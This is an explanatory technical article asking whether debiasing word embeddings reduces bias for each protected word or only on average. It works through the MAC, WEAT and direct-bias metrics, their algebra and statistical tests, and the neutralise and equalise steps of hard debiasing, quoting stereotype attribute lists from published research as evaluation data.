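# Does debiasing word embeddings reduce bias for each protected word, or only on average?

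## Word vectors, protected words and the gaps that debiasing should close

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, so programs that search documents or classify text use the vectors to represent meaning. The vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text they are learned from. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, in a widely used embedding of Google News articles. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, still list word embeddings and language models among the technologies that reflect society's stereotypes.

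Debiasing methods alter the vectors to weaken such associations, and their designers usually report success as one average over many words. Someone deciding whether to use a debiased embedding may need to know whether it is less biased for a particular word, such as "muslim", "she" or "asian".

### From neighbouring words to vectors

In the 1950s linguists such as Zellig Harris noticed that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor", for instance, both tend to occur near "eye" and "examined". The simplest way to turn this observation into numbers is to count how often other words occur near each word. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives such counts for Wikipedia. Near "cherry", the word "pie" occurs 442 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the two counts are 5 and 1,670, and for "information"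 5 and 3,325. Each pair of counts is a two-dimensional vector, which can be drawn as an arrow on a graph. The arrow for "cherry" lies almost along the "pie" axis, and the other two lie almost along the "computer" axis.

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

distance(u, v) = 1 − similarity(u, v)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow for u. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860, and the lengths are about 442 and 3,325. The similarity is 8,860 / (442 × 3,325), or about 0.006, so the distance is 0.994. For "digital" and "information", the similarity is 1.000 to three decimal places, so the distance is practically zero. The arrow for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital",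 but this doesn't affect the similarity because the formula divides by length. Without that division, frequent words would look similar to almost everything.

Counts cannot be negative, so cosine distances between count vectors stay between 0 and 1. Vectors in modern embeddings contain negative numbers, so their distances range from 0 (same direction) through 1 (a right angle, usually taken to mean the words are unrelated) to 2 (opposite directions). Despite its name, cosine distance is not strictly a distance, because going from one word to another through a third can be shorter than going directly.

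Modern embeddings replace the raw counts with much shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which an algorithm learns. The best-known algorithm is word2vec. It starts by giving every word random vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour. Then it works through the text. When it meets "apricot" next to "jam", it shifts the vectors of the two words so that their dot product rises. It also draws a few random words from the vocabulary, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and shifts their vectors so that their dot products with "apricot" fall. Formally, if w is the vector for "apricot", c the vector for its real neighbour and n₁ to nₖ the vectors for the random words, each step reduces the quantity

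−[ log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w) ]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. After many millions of such steps, words that keep the same company have similar vectors, even if they rarely stand side by side.

This procedure does not separate meaning from prejudice. If people write about Muslims in the same terms as violence, the small shifts that move "cherry" towards "strawberry" will also move "muslim" towards "violent". The embedding can even strengthen an association. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the embedding than in the statistics of its training text.

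Word2vec produces a static embedding, in which each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In a static embedding, the distance between "muslim" and "violent" is a single number that anyone with the vectors can compute, so static embeddings are convenient for studying what debiasing does to individual words.

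### Protected words and their comparison sets

A protected word names or marks a social group. To test whether an embedding associates such a word with a stereotype, one needs a list of protected words and a list of words from the stereotype, called attributes. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, compiled such lists for gender, race and religion, and applied them to word2vec vectors they had trained on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. Their religion lists have 15 protected words and 11 attributes from three stereotypes.

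| Group | Protected words | Attributes from the group's stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | judaism, jew, synagogue, torah, rabbi | greedy, cheap, hairy, liberal |
| Christians | christianity, christian, church, bible, priest | judgemental, conservative, familial |
| Muslims | islam, muslim, mosque, quran, imam | violent, terrorist, dirty, uneducated |

These lists include stereotypes so that researchers can test for them. Manzini and colleagues took the words from research on prejudice in the United States, including a 1971 study of ethnic slurs and a book on how the media portray Arabs and Muslims. The gender and race lists have the same form. The stereotype for "she" consists of jobs such as "nurse" and "secretary", and the one for "asian" includes "engineer" and "laborer".

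The attributes divide into two sets for each protected word. The associated attributes come from the stereotype of the word's own group, and the different attributes come from the stereotypes of the other groups. For "muslim", the associated attributes are "violent", "terrorist", "dirty" and "uneducated", and the different attributes are the seven from the stereotypes of Jews and Christians. "Greedy" is an associated attribute for "rabbi" but a different attribute for "quran". Of the 165 pairs of a protected word and an attribute, 55 match a word with its own group's stereotype and 110 match it with another group's.

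A protected word's distance from a stereotype word is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with. In theory unrelated words lie at a distance of 1, but in a real embedding their distances scatter. If "dirty" lies at a distance of 0.9 from "imam", "breakfast" might be just as near. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, therefore added two lists of control words, which the original study had lacked. One has more than two hundred neutral words, such as "ballpark", "tomato" and "clock". The other has more than eighty "human" words for ordinary human activities and features, such as "eat", "sleep" and "nose". The second list is needed because "imam" or "priest" may lie closer to human words than to neutral ones simply because imams and priests are people, which would not be a sign of prejudice.

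### The gap for one word

With these four sets, one can state the bias of a single protected word as a difference between two mean distances. Write p for the protected word, A for its associated attributes and C for a comparison set, which can be the different attributes, the neutral words or the human words. The gap of p against C is

gap(p, C) = (mean distance from p to the words in C) − (mean distance from p to the words in A)

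A positive gap means that the word is closer to its own group's stereotype than to the comparison set. A negative gap means the reverse, and a gap of zero means that the word is equally close to both.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print distances for the Reddit embedding before debiasing, and a few of them can illustrate how a gap is calculated. The distance from "muslim" to the associated attribute "uneducated" is 0.52. The distances to two different attributes, "hairy" and "conservative", are 0.88 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.665. On this small sample, the gap of "muslim" against different attributes is therefore 0.665 − 0.52 = 0.145. The full calculation would use all four associated attributes and all seven different ones. Even in this sample, "conservative", from the stereotype of Christians, is closer to "muslim" than "uneducated" is. Because a gap is a mean over a handful of words, one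 unusual attribute can change it considerably.

The word "quran", by contrast, has a distance of 1.12 to the associated attribute "dirty" and 1.18 to the different attribute "hairy". Both distances exceed 1, so by the textbook standard neither attribute has any similarity to "quran". The gap is still positive, at 0.06, because "quran" is closer to "dirty" than to "hairy". Moving a word far from every stereotype therefore does not necessarily remove its lean towards a particular one.

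Each of the three comparison sets tests something different. The gap against different attributes shows whether "muslim" is closer to its own group's stereotypes, such as "terrorist", than to those of other groups, such as "greedy" or "judgemental". A gap of zero could mean that "muslim" is far from all the stereotypes or equally close to all of them. The gaps against neutral and human words help separate these cases because they compare the stereotype with ordinary vocabulary. The human gap is the stricter test of the two because it discounts any closeness "muslim" has to words about people in general.

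The gender words in the same Reddit embedding show why one gap is not enough. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak estimated that, before debiasing, words such as "she" and "uncle" were on average about 0.6 from the stereotype of their own gender, about the same distance from that of the other gender, and about 0.9 from neutral and human words. The average gap against different attributes was therefore close to zero, while the gaps against both kinds of control words were around 0.3. Whether there is hardly any bias to remove or a lot depends on which of these gaps one counts as bias. The attributes in the gender lists are all occupations, and it is not obviously a fault in an embedding that "she" and "he" are closer to jobs than to neutral words such as "breakfast".

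Individual words also differ in which words are closest to them. The attributes closest to "muslim" tended to be those from its own stereotype, followed by those from other stereotypes and then the control words. Human words were closest to "priest", and the rest showed no clear order.

### What debiasing promises

Debiasing changes word vectors so that words that should be unrelated to group membership no longer lie closer to one group's words than to another's. Ben Schmidt proposed a simple version in 2015, and a year later Bolukbasi and colleagues independently introduced the more developed method that later work followed. They found the direction in the vector space that separates words like "she" from words like "he", and removed it from words like "nurse". Crowd workers rated 19% of the 150 top-scoring she–he analogies from the original embedding as stereotyped, compared with 6% from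 the debiased one.

In that work, Bolukbasi and colleagues already defined their aim in terms of single words, but they compared an attribute's distances to different protected words. They saw nothing wrong with "nurse" being close to "woman", since it is also fairly close to "man", and took the sign of bias to be that the two distances are unequal. The gap instead compares one protected word's distances to different attributes, which is what matters to someone asking how the embedding treats "muslim".

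Manzini and colleagues extended the method from two groups to three or more, which made it usable for race and religion. They judged the result by the average distance between all the protected words and all the stereotype attributes. This average rose after debiasing, so they concluded that bias had decreased.

An average of this kind can improve in several ways. For example, two protected words, P and Q, might each start at a distance of 0.7 from their associated attributes and 0.9 from the different ones. The average distance is then 0.8, and each word has a gap of 0.2. The invented figures below show three results of debiasing, all of which raise the average to 0.9.

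| | P: associated / different | Gap of P | Q: associated / different | Gap of Q | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Every gap closes | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All distances move together | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One gap closes, the other opens | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

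When a study reports that average bias has fallen, every protected word may have lost its lean towards its own stereotype, all the words may have moved away from all the stereotypes but kept their leanings, or some words may have improved while others got worse. We can't tell from the average which of these happened to "muslim", "she" or "asian".

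## What an average bias score can and cannot show

Researchers who debias an embedding usually judge the result by direct bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or the mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Each score combines many cosines into one number. Simple algebra shows what information this loses, which for MAC includes the quantity that a gap measures.

### Three scores

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias in their 2016 paper. It requires a gender direction g, which in the simplest case is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". To depend less on a single pair, they took ten pairs of this kind and used the direction along which the differences vary most, known as the first principal component. For a list N of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse" or "engineer",

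direct bias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

Here |N| is the number of neutral words, and the exponent c controls how much small cosines count. With c = 1 the score is a plain average. It is zero if every neutral word lies at a right angle to g. Because the average runs over neutral words like "nurse", it gives no separate figure for "she" or "he".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. WEAT takes two groups of protected words, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. Each protected word w gets an association score:

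s(w, A, B) = (mean similarity of w to A) − (mean similarity of w to B)

The effect size then compares the two groups:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

In a made-up example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, "he" has an average similarity of 0.65 to "boss" and "architect" and 0.15 to "nurse" and "receptionist", so its association score is the difference, 0.5. The scores of "man", "woman" and "she" are 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3. The male words average 0.4 and the female words −0.45, a difference of 0.85. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.44, gives an effect size of 1.9. The maximum is 2 when the groups are the same size.

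WEAT also comes with a permutation test, which checks whether chance could have produced the result. The test repeatedly reshuffles the protected words into new groups of the same sizes, and the p-value is the fraction of reshuffles in which the groups differ by more than the real ones.

WEAT handles two groups, so Manzini and colleagues devised MAC for lists with three or more. For a set T of protected words and k attribute sets A₁ to Aₖ,

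MAC = (1 / (|T| × k)) × Σ (mean cosine distance from t to Aⱼ), summed over every word t in T and every set Aⱼ

The name says "similarity", but the formula averages distances. A rise towards 1 therefore counts as an improvement.

### What the averages leave out

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The mean of all the dot products between two lists of vectors equals the dot product of the two mean vectors. This makes MAC much simpler than its double sum suggests. Let t̄ be the mean of the scaled vectors of all the protected words. Let ā be the mean for the attributes, taken first within each attribute set and then across the sets. Then

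MAC = 1 − t̄ · ā

For the religion lists, the MAC reduces 165 distances to the angle between two vectors and their lengths. Neither vector contains information about which word belongs to which group, so putting "quran" under Christianity and "bible" under Islam would leave the MAC exactly the same. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make this objection without the algebra, pointing out that the distance from "jew" to "greedy" counts in the same way as the distance from "quran" to "greedy", although only the first pair belongs to a stereotype.

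The weighting makes this worse because each religion word is compared with one set of stereotypes about its own religion and two sets about other religions, so two thirds of the MAC comes from the other religions' stereotypes. The score for "muslim" therefore depends mainly on how far the word is from stereotypes of Jews and Christians.

The top half of the WEAT formula reduces in a similar way. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, rewrote the association score of a single word as a dot product with the difference between two mean attribute vectors. Averaging over the two groups gives

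mean of s over X − mean of s over Y = (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

where x̄, ȳ, ā and b̄ are the mean scaled vectors of the four lists. Swapping the protected words with the attributes leaves this product unchanged. It therefore covers both views of bias: whether "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and whether "she" is closer to "nurse" than to "engineer".

Unlike MAC, WEAT accounts for which stereotype belongs to which group. Suppose A is the stereotype of group X and B is the stereotype of group Y. The association score of a word in X is its gap against different attributes, and the score of a word in Y is that gap with the sign reversed. The difference between the group means is therefore the mean gap in X plus the mean gap in Y, which is twice the average gap if the groups are the same size. This makes WEAT a better summary than MAC, but a positive gap in one group can still cancel a negative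 gap in the other.

### Two words and three outcomes

The earlier example of P and Q showed that the same rise in average distance can close the gaps or leave them unchanged. A variant shows what happens when gaps cancel. This time P and Q belong to different groups. Before debiasing, each is at distance 0.70 from its own group's stereotype and 0.80 from the other group's, so the MAC is 0.75 and both gaps are 0.10. Three debiasing methods each raise the MAC to 0.90.

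| | p: own / other | q: own / other | Gap of p | Gap of q | Average gap | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Gaps unchanged | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Gaps closed | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gaps opposed | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |

The average gap identifies the method that only pushed everything apart, because it stays at 0.10 for that method. But it doesn't distinguish the method that closed the gaps from the one that left them in opposite directions, because it is zero for both.

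In the opposed case, both words are 0.80 from p's stereotype and 1.00 from q's. The word p leans towards its own stereotype twice as strongly as before, and q now leans towards p's stereotype just as strongly. If p were "muslim" and q "christian", both would lean towards "terrorist". The WEAT difference between the groups is zero here too, because it is the sum of the two gaps, which cancel.

Because the scores average different things, they can also give different results for the same debiased embedding. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed gender directions from three static embeddings, one principal component at a time. Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings. WEAT fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components.

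Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias is concentrated in one direction, while the associations measured by WEAT are spread over many. The finding about WEAT is informative, but the one about direct bias is close to a tautology. Direct bias is the size of a word's projection onto the gender direction, so removing that direction from the word necessarily reduces its direct bias to zero. The first component accounted for only about 48% of the variation among the gendered pairs, so associations could easily remain in other directions.

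### The Reddit scores and their p-values

Manzini and colleagues used MAC to evaluate two debiasing methods on their Reddit embedding. Hard debiasing removes the directions that separate the groups, and soft debiasing shrinks them.

| Word lists | Original MAC | Hard debiasing (p-value) | Soft debiasing (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 (3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.747 (1.7 × 10⁻¹²) |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 (0.03) | 0.985 (6.2 × 10⁻⁵) |
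| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 (1.5 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.894 (0.007) |

All six scores moved towards 1, and all six changes were statistically significant.

The figures show that protected words and stereotype words moved apart on average. For religion, hard debiasing raised the MAC by 0.075, which could have happened with every gap closing or with every gap growing. Because other groups' stereotypes carry two thirds of the weight, the MAC would rise by the same amount if each word moved 0.1125 further from those stereotypes and stayed exactly as close to its own group's. Every gap would then have grown by 0.1125.

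It is also unclear how much bias there was to correct. A MAC of 0.859 means an average similarity of 0.141. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that a considerable share of neutral and human words are at least that similar to the religion words, so a similarity of this size does not by itself show bias.

The p-values come from a paired t-test. The test takes the averages that go into the MAC, each being the mean distance from one protected word to one attribute set, and subtracts the value before debiasing from the value after. If the n differences have mean m and standard deviation v, then

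t = m / (v / √n)

A large t means that a mean difference this large would be unlikely if debiasing had no systematic effect on the averages. For religion, 15 protected words and three attribute sets would give 45 differences.

The formula assumes that the 45 differences are independent, and they aren't. Debiasing gives "muslim" one new vector, and this changes all three of its averages together. A new vector for "violent" changes 15 averages, one for each protected word. In total the 45 numbers come from only 26 word vectors, to which the method applied the same kind of adjustment. If every pair of differences had a correlation of r, the variance of their mean would be larger than the test assumes by a factor of roughly

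1 + (n − 1) × r

With n = 45 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.4, so the true standard error is about 2.3 times the assumed one. The actual correlations are unknown, so one cannot simply correct the published p-values. The smallest might well remain significant after correction, but the 0.03 for hard debiasing on race would not, even if the correction were slight.

Testing significance is also odd here, because debiasing is a fixed calculation on known vectors. For the listed words, the change in MAC is exact and doesn't depend on chance. A p-value makes sense only if those words stand in for a larger population of words that researchers might have listed, and the 11 religion attributes are hardly a random sample of such words. Even with a larger sample, the test concerns only the mean distance, so a tiny p-value is strong evidence that the average moved but no evidence about the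 gap for "muslim".

### A simulation without bias

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that tests on averages of this sort "manufacture false confidence", and they tried to show it by simulating an embedding with no bias. They imagined two groups of eight protected words and two sets of eight attributes. Because they drew all 256 cosine values from one normal distribution (with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, roughly the spread they had seen among neutral words), any difference between the groups is noise.

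Next they listed all 12,870 ways to split the 16 words into two equal groups and picked one to examine. Its test statistic, the difference between the two groups' summed association scores, was 0.39, with a permutation p-value of 0.011. Its effect size was 1.27, which most readers would call large. A plot of the individual distances showed nothing remarkable apart from a few outliers.

They then drew 10,000 new samples from the same bias-free distribution. About 1% had a test statistic as extreme as 0.39, but they reported an effect size as extreme as 1.27 in about 38%. They concluded that a seemingly large effect size is not strong evidence of bias.

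The argument is weaker than it looks because they chose the split for being unusual, as they say themselves. Among 12,870 ways of dividing up noise, well over a hundred will have a p-value of about 0.01 or less, so searching for one and finding it proves little. The test is sound if its p-value matches how often such a result arises by chance. Here the permutation test gave 0.011 and the simulation gave 0.01, so the test was almost exactly right.

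The 38% would be damning for the effect size if it were right, but it doesn't fit the formula. In the simulation the association scores of the 16 words are independent draws from a normal distribution, so an effect size d converts directly into an ordinary t statistic with 14 degrees of freedom:

t = d × √14 / √(4 − d²)

For d = 1.27, t is about 3.08. A value that extreme, in either direction, occurs by chance in roughly 0.8% of samples. This agrees with the 0.0086 that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak themselves obtained for the same effect size by reshuffling the words. The effect size that chance matches or exceeds 38% of the time is only about 0.47. The axis of their plot of simulated effect sizes runs to 5, although the formula cannot give a value above 2, so the simulation most likely standardised the differences in some other way. Whatever the reason, the simulation does not show that large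 effect sizes are common without bias.

A better objection is that a large effect size can describe a small difference in distance. A test statistic of 0.39 is a sum over eight words per group, so the mean difference between the groups is 0.39 / 8, or about 0.05 on the cosine scale. The effect size is 1.27 because the formula divides this difference by the spread of the association scores, which is only about 0.04. Averaging over eight attributes in each set has halved that spread from 0.08, and longer attribute lists would shrink it further.

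Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak ran t-tests on the individual distances in their chosen split. For attribute set A, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 0.005 to 0.061, with a p-value of 0.02. For set B, it ran from −0.03 to 0.009, with a p-value of 0.22. They describe 0.02 as more than ten times the permutation p-value, but it is only about twice as large, and each of their tests covers only half of the contrast that WEAT measures. Still, a reader learns much more from an interval in units of distance than from a score of 1.27.

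They extend their criticism of WEAT to the t-test behind the MAC results, where it is stronger. WEAT's permutation test moves whole words between groups, so each word's distances stay together, but the t-test treats averages that share a word as if they were independent.

### When a score of zero should mean no bias

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) sets out two logical requirements for a measure of bias. A score is trustworthy if it takes its "no bias" value only when every word is equally similar to all the groups. It is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute vectors, which differ from one embedding to the next.

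The first requirement rests on a strict definition of bias. A revised version of *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) defines a set of words as biased if at least one word in it is biased, even if the biases cancel on average. This definition is hard to fault as a standard for what "zero" should mean, and someone concerned with one particular word needs it. Some would find it too strict for practice, because no real embedding gives exactly equal similarities.

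None of the three scores meets it. Direct bias fails because the first principal component can miss the difference between the groups. Take two female words at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) and their male counterparts at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The vectors vary most vertically, so the method takes the vertical direction as the gender direction, although only the horizontal coordinate separates female from male. A word pointing up gets the worst possible direct bias of 1 although it is equally similar to both groups, while a word pointing right gets a perfect 0 although it is closer to both male words than to either female one. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the example is extreme, but direct bias can err in this way whenever words vary more within the groups than between them.

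The WEAT effect size is comparable, since it always lies between −2 and 2, but it is not trustworthy. If the words differ in their associations but the two groups have the same average, the effect size is zero, however biased individual words are. If all the words have exactly the same association, as p and q do in the opposed case above and as all words do under perfect fairness, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

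The effect size can also fall as stereotypes get stronger. If the association scores are 0.1 and 0.1 in one group and −0.1 and −0.1 in the other, the effect size is 2. Changing one word in each group to 0.3 and −0.3 doubles the difference between the groups, but the spread of the scores more than doubles, so the effect size drops to 1.8. Schröder and colleagues report a much larger drop in the language model BERT, from 1.73 to −0.09, after replacing "sociologist" with the more strongly stereotyped "nurse". This cannot be right as described, because a more female-leaning word in the female group widens the difference between the groups, so the effect size might shrink but could not change sign.

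WEAT also misses what Schröder and colleagues call skew, where all the words lean the same way on average, because it compares the groups only with each other. This still leads to mistakes in current work. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 for job advertisements in two modern embedding models, using 20 advertisements with "agentic" wording and 20 with "communal" wording. It infers from these that the communal ones must lie closer to female than to male attributes. The effect size shows only that they lean more towards the female side than the agentic ones do, and both groups could lean male. This can be checked in the paper's plot of each advertisement's association, but not from an effect size.

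MAC performs worst. Its "no bias" value is 1, and a word that lies at 0.8 from one stereotype and 1.2 from another averages exactly 1. MAC doesn't respond to skew or to stereotypes that differ between groups. In 2021 Schröder and colleagues counted it as comparable if there are fewer attributes than dimensions, but in the table of their revised version they mark it as failing this requirement too. They had already advised against using MAC at all.

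The association score of a single word is trustworthy in the sense that it is zero exactly when the word is equally similar to both attribute sets. With two groups, the size of the score is the difference between the word's similarities to the two sets, and the sign shows which similarity is greater. Its weakness is that its largest possible value equals the length of ā − b̄, the difference between the mean attribute vectors. If debiasing moves these mean vectors closer together, the largest possible score falls for every word.

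Schröder and colleagues built their own score, SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings), by dividing out that length and then averaging absolute values:

SAME = (1/|W|) × Σ |cos(w, ā − b̄)|, summed over the words w in W

For three or more groups, the procedure compares one group with each of the others in turn and subtracts the directions it has already counted. Because absolute values can't cancel, SAME is zero only if every word is unbiased. If the length of ā − b̄ stays the same, the score in the example of p and q correctly stays the same when the gaps are unchanged, falls to zero when they close, and doubles when they are opposed.

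SAME is still an average, though. If two words each start with a gap of 0.20 and end with gaps of 0 and 0.30, the mean absolute gap falls from 0.20 to 0.15, even though the second word's gap has grown by 50%. When a score is trustworthy, zero means no bias, but debiased embeddings rarely reach zero in practice, and a drop to a score above zero doesn't show which words improved.

### MAC in current use

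MAC is still in use despite these objections. According to the documentation of WEFE, a software library for measuring bias in embeddings, values closer to 1 mean less bias. But the documentation also describes the score as an average of similarities, in which case a value of 1 would mean that the protected words and the stereotypes pointed in identical directions.

Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *From Prejudice to Parity*, chose MAC as their primary metric for DeepSoftDebias, a neural-network version of soft debiasing. They applied it to word vectors taken from large language models. For RoBERTa, MAC on the gender lists rose from 0.025 to 0.890. They concluded that the method decreases bias, in nearly the same words Manzini and colleagues had used five years earlier. They also evaluated the method with two tests on stereotyped sentences.

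Before debiasing, RoBERTa's MAC was 0.025 for gender, race and religion alike, which means an average similarity of 0.975 between protected words and attributes on three unrelated sets of word lists. Almost all of the model's word vectors probably point in nearly the same direction, so that "muslim" is close to "terrorist" and about equally close to everything else. Stereotypes could hardly produce such high similarity on all three sets. Schröder and colleagues had warned that MAC might detect bias merely because the vectors are close together in general.

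In such an embedding, the MAC can rise greatly while the gaps widen. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part, which accounts for 97.5% of its squared length, and an individual part at a right angle to it. Gaps between stereotypes come only from the individual parts, so they appear at one fortieth of their size. Subtracting the shared part and rescaling the vectors to length 1 makes every gap 40 times as large. It also raises the MAC from 0.025 to about 1 if the individual parts are unrelated on average. DeepSoftDebias does something more complicated and may well have narrowed the gaps, but we can't tell from its rise in MAC from 0.025 to 0.890.

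*Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired MAC with a second score, which is higher when an embedding more strongly supports stereotyped analogies such as "male is to doctor as female is to nurse". Soft debiasing for gender, applied to word2vec vectors trained on Google News, improved the MAC from 0.813 to 0.896 but worsened the analogy score from 0.147 to 0.212. Hard debiasing barely changed either score, at 0.823 and 0.139. Of the three embeddings, including the original, the soft-debiased one therefore had the best average on MAC and the worst average on the analogy score.

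Sun and colleagues sensibly concluded that debiasing does not reduce all kinds of bias uniformly. In a footnote, they justify using MAC on the grounds that it improves on WEAT for lists with several groups, but the 2021 paper they cite for this advised against using MAC.

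## What debiasing does to one word's distances

Hard debiasing changes stereotype words and protected words differently. In its standard form, it makes "terrorist" equally close to "muslim", "christian" and "jew", but "muslim" can still be closer to "terrorist" than to "greedy". The same arithmetic forces the average of such gaps across the protected words to zero, or very near it, however large the individual gaps are.

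### Finding the bias subspace

The method starts with defining sets, whose words differ mainly in the social group they refer to. "She" and "he" form one such set, and "synagogue", "church" and "mosque" form another. For each set Dᵢ, Manzini and colleagues compute the mean vector μᵢ and subtract it from the vector of each word. This removes what the words share (all three are places of worship) and leaves what separates them. Principal component analysis then finds the k directions along which these differences vary most:

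B = first k principal components of the differences w − μᵢ, over all words w in all sets Dᵢ

B is the bias subspace. Any vector v has a part inside it,

v_B = (v · b₁) b₁ + … + (v · bₖ) bₖ

where b₁ to bₖ are the k directions, each of length 1. The rest of the vector, v − v_B, is at a right angle to B.

A single direction can run from female to male, but three groups have no such pair of extremes. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that with three groups they can measure the size of a word's bias component but not the extremes of each group. They suggest choosing k, the number of directions, by looking at how much of the variation each direction explains. *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, the code that Thomas Manzini published with the paper, uses k = 1 by default and k = 2 in an example for religion.

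### Neutralising and equalising

Neutralising applies to words that ought to have nothing to do with group membership. It removes the part of the vector a that lies in B and stretches the remainder back to length 1:

a′ = (a − a_B) / ‖a − a_B‖

Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help pick out 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier on them to find more. This gave 6,449 gender-specific words in a vocabulary of 3 million, and they treated the rest as neutral. Neutralising changes most words only slightly. Across 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the gender component averaged 0.08 in size, and removing a component of that size changes a word's similarity to any other word by at most about 0.08.

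Equalising applies to the protected words. For an equality set E with mean μ, each word w gets the new vector

w′ = (μ − μ_B) + √(1 − ‖μ − μ_B‖²) × (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

The part μ − μ_B is the same for every word in the set. The rest lies inside B and points in the direction in which w differed from the mean, scaled so that w′ has length 1. After equalising, "muslim", "christian" and "jew" therefore differ only within the bias subspace. Manzini and colleagues use the defining sets as the equality sets too.

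The formula subtracts μ_B because all the words in a set can lie on one side of the subspace. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because people write "male nurse" more often than they specify that a soldier is male. Without the subtraction, both words would end up with the same vector.

A made-up example in three dimensions shows the two steps at work. The bias subspace is the first coordinate.

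| Step | she | he | nurse | Distance she–nurse | Distance he–nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Neutralise "nurse" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Equalise "she" and "he" | (0.59, 0.7, 0.4) | (−0.59, 0.7, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neutralising "nurse" narrows the difference between its distances to "she" and "he" but doesn't close it, because "she" and "he" also differ outside the gender direction. Equalising closes it by replacing both distances with their mean. "He" ends up much closer to "nurse" than it started. The average distance falls from 0.34 to 0.30, which would be an increase in bias as measured by MAC.

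Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted equalising to handle cases like "babysit", which was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" for reasons that the gender direction did not fully capture. They also pointed out that equalising these two words erases a real distinction, since only "grandfather" has a legal sense, as in grandfathering a regulation. The loss could be greater for religion. If "arabic" is on the list of neutral words, equalising leaves "quran" no closer to it than "bible" is.

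### Why the gaps cancel

Take any neutralised attribute a′ and any equalised word w′. The part of w′ that distinguishes it from the rest of its set lies in B, and a′ has no component there. Their similarity is therefore

w′ · a′ = (μ − μ_B) · a′

The right-hand side no longer depends on the individual word. Bolukbasi and colleagues proved this in 2016, and it achieves their goal of making a neutral word exactly as close to one word of an equality set as to any other.

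Because a′ has no component in B, the right-hand side also equals μ · a′, the average of the set's similarities to a′ before equalising. Equalising therefore moves some words closer to an attribute and others further away, by amounts that cancel. The average distance changes only because of neutralising, and that change depends on the set's words only through their mean. If the original vectors have length 1, the set's average similarity to an attribute is μ · a before debiasing and (μ − μ_B) · a / ‖a − a_B‖ afterwards. For protected words in complete equality sets, the change in MAC therefore doesn't depend on how differently "muslim" and "christian" were related to "terrorist".

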